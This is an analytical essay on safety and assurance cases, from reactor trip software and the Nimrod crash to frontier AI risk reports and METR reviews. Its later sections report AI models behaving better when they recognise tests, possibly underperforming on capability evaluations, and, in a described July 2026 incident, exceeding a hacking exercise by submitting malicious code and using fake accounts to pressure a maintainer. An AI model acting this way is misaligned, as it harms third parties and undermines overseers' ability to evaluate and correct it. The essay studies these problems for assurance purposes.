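Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, distinguish doubt about evidence from doubt about assumptions. Suppose that tests of the trip function would justify 90% confidence if their assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that they aren't. To be cautious, take the top claim to be false whenever the assumptions are. The doubt is then

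0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19

which leaves 81% confidence. More clean tests reduce only the first term, so even an unlimited number could not raise confidence above 90%.

Now add a proof that the program contains no faults. If its assumptions hold, the claim is certainly true, but again there is a 10% chance that they don't. With both legs,

doubt ≤ 0.1 × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both sets are false)

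If the two sets of assumptions are independent, this is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019, and confidence rises to 98.1%. If they are always false together, confidence is 90%, the same as the proof provides alone. The table also shows the results for two legs that both rely on testing. For these, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid legs are no better than one.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two testing legs | Confidence from tests and a proof |
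|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0 | 90% | 99% |

It is quite plausible that both legs share a mistake. An engineer who misunderstands when the reactor should trip may put the same error into the formal specification and the test oracle, and then the proof will succeed and the tests will pass. Bloomfield and Littlewood think that finding a false assumption in one leg should usually make assessors more suspicious of the other, because it suggests that the team doesn't understand the system well.

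They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their results, even though different groups repeated the measurements.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled these links in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In one example, a testing leg and a proof leg each left a doubt of 0.12 about whether the pfd was below 10⁻³. Together they left a doubt of 0.045, which is a useful improvement but about three times the 0.0144 that comes from multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

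A successful proof slightly lowered confidence below what testing alone gave when errors in the specification and errors in the oracle were very strongly linked. Littlewood and Wright assume that every program passes verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. If it is, the oracle is probably wrong too, and the clean test results are weaker evidence. They don't know whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to this result.

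The legs can also contradict each other. A failure in testing refutes a proof that the program has no faults of that kind, even if the tests still support a modest reliability claim. For example, one failure in 6,636 demands is consistent with 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, but the engineers would still have to find out why the proof was wrong.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. In the preceding years, BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

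The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire danger and prevented the accident.

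He therefore criticised how people had prepared the case more than the idea of having one. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors.

Assurance 2.0 would have treated the open hazards as unanswered defeaters, leaving the claim that the aircraft was safe unsupported. But a team convinced of its aircraft's safety can dismiss defeaters too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thoroughly examined than it is. The paper proposes recording each doubt's reasoning, assumptions and possible impact, especially when someone dismisses the doubt, so that reviewers can check the decision.

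### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that trying to show that a system is safe tends to lead to confirmation bias, because people look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Hazard analysts instead look for ways the system could cause harm, and Leveson thinks safety work should keep that emphasis.

Some practitioners share her concern. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. Some worried that manufacturers had so much freedom in constructing a case that they could overlook or omit a safety problem.

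Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a danger. They note that good outside reviewers help, but are usually involved only occasionally and late in the work. To counter the bias throughout development, they recommend searching for defeaters and asking whether the evidence would also fit the opposite claim. They also suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong objection to succeed, whereas the team that wrote the original case has to deal with every objection.

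A countercase largely answers Leveson's objection if its writers are independent and have enough time and access to the system. Most of the objection remains if the developers choose all the defeaters themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper left the usefulness of countercases to be evaluated later.

### Putting a number on confidence

Partial doubt is hard to express with defeaters. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to give each claim a numerical confidence and calculate the confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that assessing risk properly requires such numbers.

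Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these methods for NASA. They changed the inputs in the inventors' own examples and found that all twelve methods could give implausible results.

In one example, a system's safety depended on eliminating two hazards and on the hazard list being complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.46% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.01%, meaning that the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard, the result fell only to 86.40%.

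Another weakness of methods that average confidence is that splitting a claim into smaller ones can raise the average without any new evidence. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that these examples don't defeat their method, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as sound. They argue that reviewers would reject a case whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. They also consider dividing one claim into ten artificial, since each part would normally have less evidence, and therefore less confidence, than the whole.

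The first reply is persuasive for extreme cases but less so for a claim at 50% or 70%, where reviewers might disagree about whether it is sound. It also makes the result depend mainly on the reviewers' judgement, with the calculation as a supplement, as Bloomfield and Rushby intend. They recommend using the numbers mostly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help.

They also no longer use their earlier calculation as a general method. It multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so a large case always got a low score. With 100 independent claims at 99% each, confidence in the top claim would be 37%. The new method uses different formulas for different kinds of steps. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts. For tests that give 95% confidence and code analysis that gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,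 so confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the combined 99.5% by their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from tests alone. This is too pessimistic if independence is the only doubt, because even completely overlapping methods should leave the assessor with at least 95%. A sensible answer would lie between 95% and 99.5%.

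Graydon and Holloway concluded that quantitative methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. The 2025 method avoids some of their counterexamples, but Bloomfield and Rushby support it with reasoning and worked examples rather than a trial in which practitioners apply it to cases with known flaws.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The direct evidence is weak. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on how to write one, without testing whether safety cases worked. In the interviews by Cheng and colleagues, seven of the nine participants said safety cases helped developers and assessors communicate, and three said they encouraged more rigorous thinking about safety. The participants also found large cases hard to navigate and to keep up to date as the software changed. These are the opinions of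 the nine people who agreed to take part, out of 45 invited, and the study did not compare accident rates.

Britain's offshore oil industry has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since regulations introduced safety cases in 1992, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Such disasters were already rare. If they happened on average once in 20 years and nothing had changed, there would still be about an 18% chance of none in 34 years. Safety cases were also only one of 106 recommendations from the public inquiry, and the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so any improvement could have had other causes.

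Airliners have an excellent safety record under a system based mainly on compliance with detailed standards, so a formal assurance case is not essential. Defenders of assurance cases can reply that aviation has decades of experience to draw on in its standards. Two of Cheng's participants thought assurance cases were particularly useful for new products that existing standards don't cover. That is plausible, but new products also have the least operating experience to check the argument against.

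Researchers could learn more without waiting for accidents. They could plant mistakes in the evidence for a system, give some reviewers a structured case and others the same material as ordinary reports, and count how many each group finds. The experiment could also test whether asking for defeaters helps reviewers find problems or just gives them more to read.

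## Do these methods carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers train a neural network to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. No programmer writes the rules the finished model follows. A model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. It could also cause one by pursuing harmful aims its developers never intended, a failure researchers call misalignment.

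AI companies have borrowed some vocabulary from critical systems engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both include safety cases in their risk management policies. But a safety case only organises evidence, and much of the evidence for a reactor's protection system comes from work that nobody yet knows how to do for a frontier model.

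### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. The table applies them to a reactor trip function and to a frontier model.

| Step | Reactor trip function | What exists for a frontier model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | One plant with known sensors and operators | A list of permitted uses | A limit on who uses the model, for what, and with which tools |
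| 2. State the system requirements | Trip when two of four readings exceed the limit | General aims, such as being helpful, honest and harmless | A rule that settles whether a given answer is right |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | A fault schedule | Descriptions of a few kinds of catastrophe | A systematic search for others |
| 4. Set safety requirements | A pfd below 10⁻⁴ | Capability thresholds that call for extra safeguards | An agreed tolerable frequency of harm |
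| 5. Validate those requirements | A check that the trip limits deal with every listed fault | Review by experts and outside evaluators | Good evidence that a model below the thresholds can't cause the harm |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Logic diagrams and code | The network's design and its weights | An account of how the weights produce behaviour |
| 7. Verify the result | Proof, code analysis and tests | Tests, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | A reason to generalise from the tests |
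| 8. Write the assurance case | A safety case | Risk reports and draft safety cases | Accepted theories that connect the evidence to the claims |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system that learns from data, because engineers know too little about how it works in a particular instance. Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for frontier models, because developers sell them as components for uses that other people choose.

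An organization that chooses a specific use for a model can do some of the missing safety analysis. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters. The hospital's engineers can list the users and the hazards, such as a wrong dose, and require every dose in a letter to match the prescription record. A short program can then act as a guard and block any letter that doesn't match, without anyone having to understand the neural network. But the hospital's safety case doesn't cover other uses of the same model, such as writing software for a bank.

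A guard like this needs something simple to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to monitoring an animal by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, or a reactor by a few pressures, temperatures and flows. Nobody has found a similarly short list of measurements that would show whether a general-purpose assistant is helping to plan an attack. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest taking some representative applications through all eight steps to find out where the usual assurance methods are good enough.

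In 2024 they also criticized the AI safety frameworks they had examined for relying on weak tests and on further adjustment of the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. Practice has since changed somewhat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes separate safeguards around the company's internal use of its models, including monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of proposed code changes.

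Step 6 is missing a way to use the network's weights to establish a fact about all prompts, such as that the model will never give working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer has every weight and can calculate how the network will respond to any one prompt, apart from the randomness that developers deliberately add to the choice of words. But a frontier model has nothing comparable to the proof for the small trip function or the fracture equation for steel, so assurance depends heavily on tests.

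### New uses and attackers

Under the zero-failure rule, 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ if the tests have the same distribution as real use. For a frontier model, the distribution of real use keeps changing as users find new tasks and connect the model to new tools. Developers also often replace the model itself within months.

The scale of use is a problem even if the distribution of conversations doesn't change. A million tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per conversation. If people hold a hundred million conversations with the model each day, that bound allows up to about 300 failures a day. Most would be harmless. A tester would need about 110 billion tests without a failure to have 95% confidence of less than one expected failure in a year of such use.

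Attackers create a different difficulty because, unlike the floods and earthquakes that threaten a nuclear plant, they can choose inputs that target a system's weakest point. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusal to help with weapons. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it by starting from a near miss, varying the wording and keeping whatever works better, much as a fuzzer does with a program. If the attacker then publishes the prompt, thousands of people may use it, and it would no longer be rare.

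Testers can respond by imitating attackers, a practice known as red teaming, and sampling attackers instead of prompts. Suppose ten independent teams each spend a month trying to get past the safeguards, and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the share of similar teams that would succeed could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The result applies only to teams with similar skill, time and access. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend borrowing the design basis threat, which specifies the most capable attacker a system must withstand. A developer could then at least say which attackers its tests represented. A more skilled attacker, or one helped by a better AI system, would be outside the design basis, just as the Fukushima tsunami was outside the plant's.

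### When a model recognises a test

Unlike reactor protection software, a frontier model can behave better when it is being tested, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and may detect that a situation looks artificial.

Suppose a model recognises a proportion r of its tests. Its overall failure rate in testing is then

r × (failure rate in recognised tests) + (1 − r) × (failure rate in the others)

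If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the second term gives testers information about real use. With r at 90%, 30,000 clean tests count as only 3,000, and support a failure probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. If r could be 100%, the tests support no claim about failures in real use. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

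An incident in July 2026 showed that the opposite mistake is also dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the models it tested access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

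Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

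To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A mistaken belief would partly excuse the attacks but doesn't fully explain them, because the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

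Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Test results alone may be unable to settle it. As an illustration, suppose an old model attacks in 20% of runs and a new one in 4%:

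| Explanation | Attack rate in tests | Attack rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Training reduced attacks everywhere | 4% | 4% |
| The new model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those | 4% | 20% |

The same doubt applies to other encouraging results. In one set of tests, AISI checked whether models would continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

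### Interpretability as the missing theory

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the numbers a neural network computes as it runs that correspond to concepts or plans. If they could predict behaviour from those patterns as reliably as engineers predict failure from a crack's depth, assessors would have a method for AI similar to fracture mechanics.

Researchers can already measure some of the relevant patterns inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Such an experiment helps to separate the two explanations in the table above, but weakening a pattern can also disturb other behaviour, and the model may have other ways to recognise a test.

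They can also check whether their methods find known faults. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. The experiment resembles the blind trials that qualify ultrasonic inspectors on steel with known cracks. Like those trials, it shows only that the methods can find faults similar to the planted ones, and one model is a very small sample.

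Nobody yet has an equivalent of the fracture equation for predicting how a model will behave in untested situations. If training produced a single trait that governed the model's behaviour everywhere, good behaviour in a few settings would be strong evidence about the rest. The AISI replays give a reason not to assume this, since Mythos 5 could answer that an attack would harm real people and still attack. Testers are like an engineer who has aged a cable at 130 °C and doesn't know whether the same reaction takes place at 50 °C.

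A useful theory would predict where the effects of training stop. Researchers could test such a theory the way nuclear engineers test their accident models. They would examine an AI model's internal patterns, predict how often it should misbehave in a set of new situations, and write those predictions down before running the tests. If the predictions kept proving correct, assessors would have some reason to trust the theory's predictions for situations too dangerous to stage.

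For now, interpretability can provide one line of evidence in a safety case. It is most convincing when it finds something wrong, such as a sign that a model is hiding its intentions. If researchers find nothing, that is weak evidence of safety unless they know how often their tools miss such signs.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Two papers in 2024 set much of the direction for AI safety cases. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

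| Argument | What it claims | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests underestimate what it can do |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | The model or a user gets round them |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but won't | Good behaviour in tests doesn't carry over to real use |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser has the same fault |

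In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that a safety case might contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers would assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues see the safety case as a useful check on a company's safety framework. The framework may call for extra safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, but the safety case has to justify that threshold by explaining why a model below it is safe enough.

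Their illustration uses an inability argument. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ per year, about as strict as the target for a reactor vessel. The evidence includes expert opinion on which capabilities would be dangerous, tests showing that the model lacks them, and a report from outside red teams.

Buhl and colleagues present this case only as a sketch and don't claim it would be sound. There is a large gap between its evidence and its objective. The tests might show that a model can't design a dangerous virus, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year. TAGSI had to make a similar leap for reactor vessels, but it could start from the record of conventional pressure vessels, whereas there is no such starting point for catastrophes caused by AI.

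Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think the term "safety case" is used in this literature without much of the method behind it. The usual approach is to take a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, by contrast, engineers make decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. The York researchers also point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

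They would start with a hazard analysis and continue until the model's retirement. For each hazard, developers would first try to eliminate it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then have a named person or organisation accept what remains. For help with biological or chemical weapons, the work might go as follows:

1. Trace the hazard to its source. The model can help because its training data include relevant science, and there are too many data to remove all of it.
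2. Train the model to refuse dangerous requests.
3. Because this training is imperfect, also train the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers.
4. Record the risk that remains, and decide whether to accept it.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute aircraft accidents to missed hazards and bad requirements, which supports this emphasis. Feakins and colleagues are somewhat hard on Buhl and colleagues, who do mention that developers can start a safety case before building the system and update it throughout its life.

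A fuller process still can't supply the missing theory. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction, in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates come from tests, and the models may have recognized that they were being tested, as with the results for newer Claude models. Aviation can rely on careful development partly because decades of flights have shown how well that approach works, but AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risks.

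Hazard analysis also requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. Assessors usually weigh the probability of a harm against its severity, but Feakins and colleagues observe that even a tiny chance of human extinction would seem to have infinite weight. They turn to the British principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop when the expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works for ordinary accidents, but if the harm really is infinite, no expense is disproportionate and the operator can never stop. Somebody would still have to set a limit on the risk, as the nuclear and aviation industries did with their targets.

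The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases for a different reason. He thinks writing one puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, when they would do better to collect evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because the writers would still be working towards a conclusion their employer wants. Nancy Leveson made much the same point about safety cases in general. A countercase by an independent team is a good remedy here too, provided the team can study the model itself and not just the developer's account of it.

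Assurance also requires claims precise enough to challenge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators generate new evidence than check the steps of a structured safety case. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators.

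Her priorities are sensible for now, because a structured argument can't make up for missing evidence. The two kinds of work help each other, since a safety case shows which assumption most needs an experiment. Companies also have to decide whether to release a model even if the science is unfinished.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to avoid relying so heavily on tests. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, a family of methods built from three parts. A formal specification defines unacceptable outcomes, and a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions. A verifier then checks a proof that those effects will satisfy the specification, or at least that the probability of violating it is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea.

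Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant, where a tank must stay below 200 °C. The process might work like this:

1. The AI system proposes a sequence of valve settings.
2. The world model, which contains the chemistry and the heat flows, gives the range of temperatures that could follow.
3. The verifier checks a proof that the whole range stays below 200 °C.
4. If the proof is valid, the plant carries out the plan. Otherwise a simple controller keeps the plant in a safe state.

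The verifier checks each plan rather than the neural network that produced it, so using it doesn't require an understanding of how the network works. This partly answers a concern from Feakins and colleagues, who expect the complexity of general-purpose neural networks to make formal methods difficult to apply. Better AI could also make the approach more practical by reducing the work needed to produce proofs.

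Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI an exception among proposals that otherwise offer only weak assurance, but they find only three of the eight steps in it. The world model belongs to step 1, the specification to step 4 and the verifier to step 7. Hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they regard as the most important and failure-prone steps, are absent or at best implicit. In the chemical plant, a valid proof about temperature gives no protection if the danger is a toxic gas that forms at 150 °C.

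The world model is probably the hardest part to extend to general-purpose AI. Engineers can predict temperatures in a tank fairly well. To prove that an email won't harm anyone, they would need a model of how its reader and everyone the reader talks to would respond. The AISI incident involved this kind of effect, because the fake accounts were meant to influence a person.

Engineers can avoid some of this by specifying actions instead of consequences. A rule that no data may leave the test network requires a model of only the network and, if enforced correctly, would have prevented the attack on the software project. But it would also prevent the AI system from doing anything that requires the internet. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for limited uses, where engineers can also do the hazard analysis and the other missing steps. It is much less useful for an assistant that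 users want to do almost anything.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report is one of the fullest real arguments that a frontier developer has published about misalignment. It concerns the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In shortened form, it makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
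2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that shows itself widely, but that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are also somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
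7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This safety case covers more of the eight engineering steps than many earlier AI safety cases did. Claim 7 is about whether the hazard analysis is complete, which older cases often left unstated. The argument also combines inability, control and trustworthiness. The report includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but provides little independent assurance because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

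Anthropic supports claim 3 with several lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. If each of these two lines left a 10% doubt and they were independent, the combined doubt would be 1%. But both depend partly on observing model behaviour, and the report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If there is a 5% chance that this has made both lines of evidence worthless, a cautious assessor should keep a doubt of at least 5%, however many more tests of the same kind the models pass.

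METR published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

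METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that were left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

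Anthropic and METR largely agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about what supported it. Anthropic had offered several arguments, and METR relied mostly on one of them, the inability argument.

Such an argument can be very strong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil reactor, which can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Nobody has to estimate how often the control system fails, because no failure could produce that explosion. An inability argument for AI has the same advantage, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are.

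The support for it is much weaker, though. Physicists can measure fissile material, and better software doesn't turn a reactor into a bomb. Evaluators have to infer a model's capabilities from tests, and the model might deliberately do badly on them. Better tools, more computing time or further training can also make the model more capable after the tests.

### When an inability argument expires

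The argument therefore needs an expiry condition. In the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once either allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

A developer might try to calculate how long the argument will last, as engineers calculate how long a crack will take to reach its critical depth. Suppose a model would need to complete projects that take a skilled person 480 hours before it could cause a catastrophe, and in tests it can manage only 30-hour projects. The length it can manage must double four times to reach 480 hours, so if it doubles every four months, the argument lasts 16 months. If the tests underestimated that length by a factor of four, the argument lasts eight months. If the doubling time also falls to two months, it lasts four months.

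Engineers assessing a crack have measured growth rates and a critical depth from fracture mechanics. A model's capabilities can suddenly start growing faster or slower, and the level at which they become dangerous is a matter of judgement. Even a model's current capabilities are uncertain. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

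An early warning threshold is meant to alert a developer before the inability argument fails. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was still low. But if a developer and its reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, they may also disagree about when the inability argument no longer holds.

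A simpler rule is to limit each case to particular models. Anthropic's practice has varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that also covered future models within a specified scope. The February 2026 case on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the case didn't adequately support its conclusion even for those models. The August report covers models as of 15 July, so it doesn't cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released later.

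The company can write a new inability argument for each model only while the models remain incapable of causing a catastrophe. After that, it would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the August case that METR had the least confidence in.
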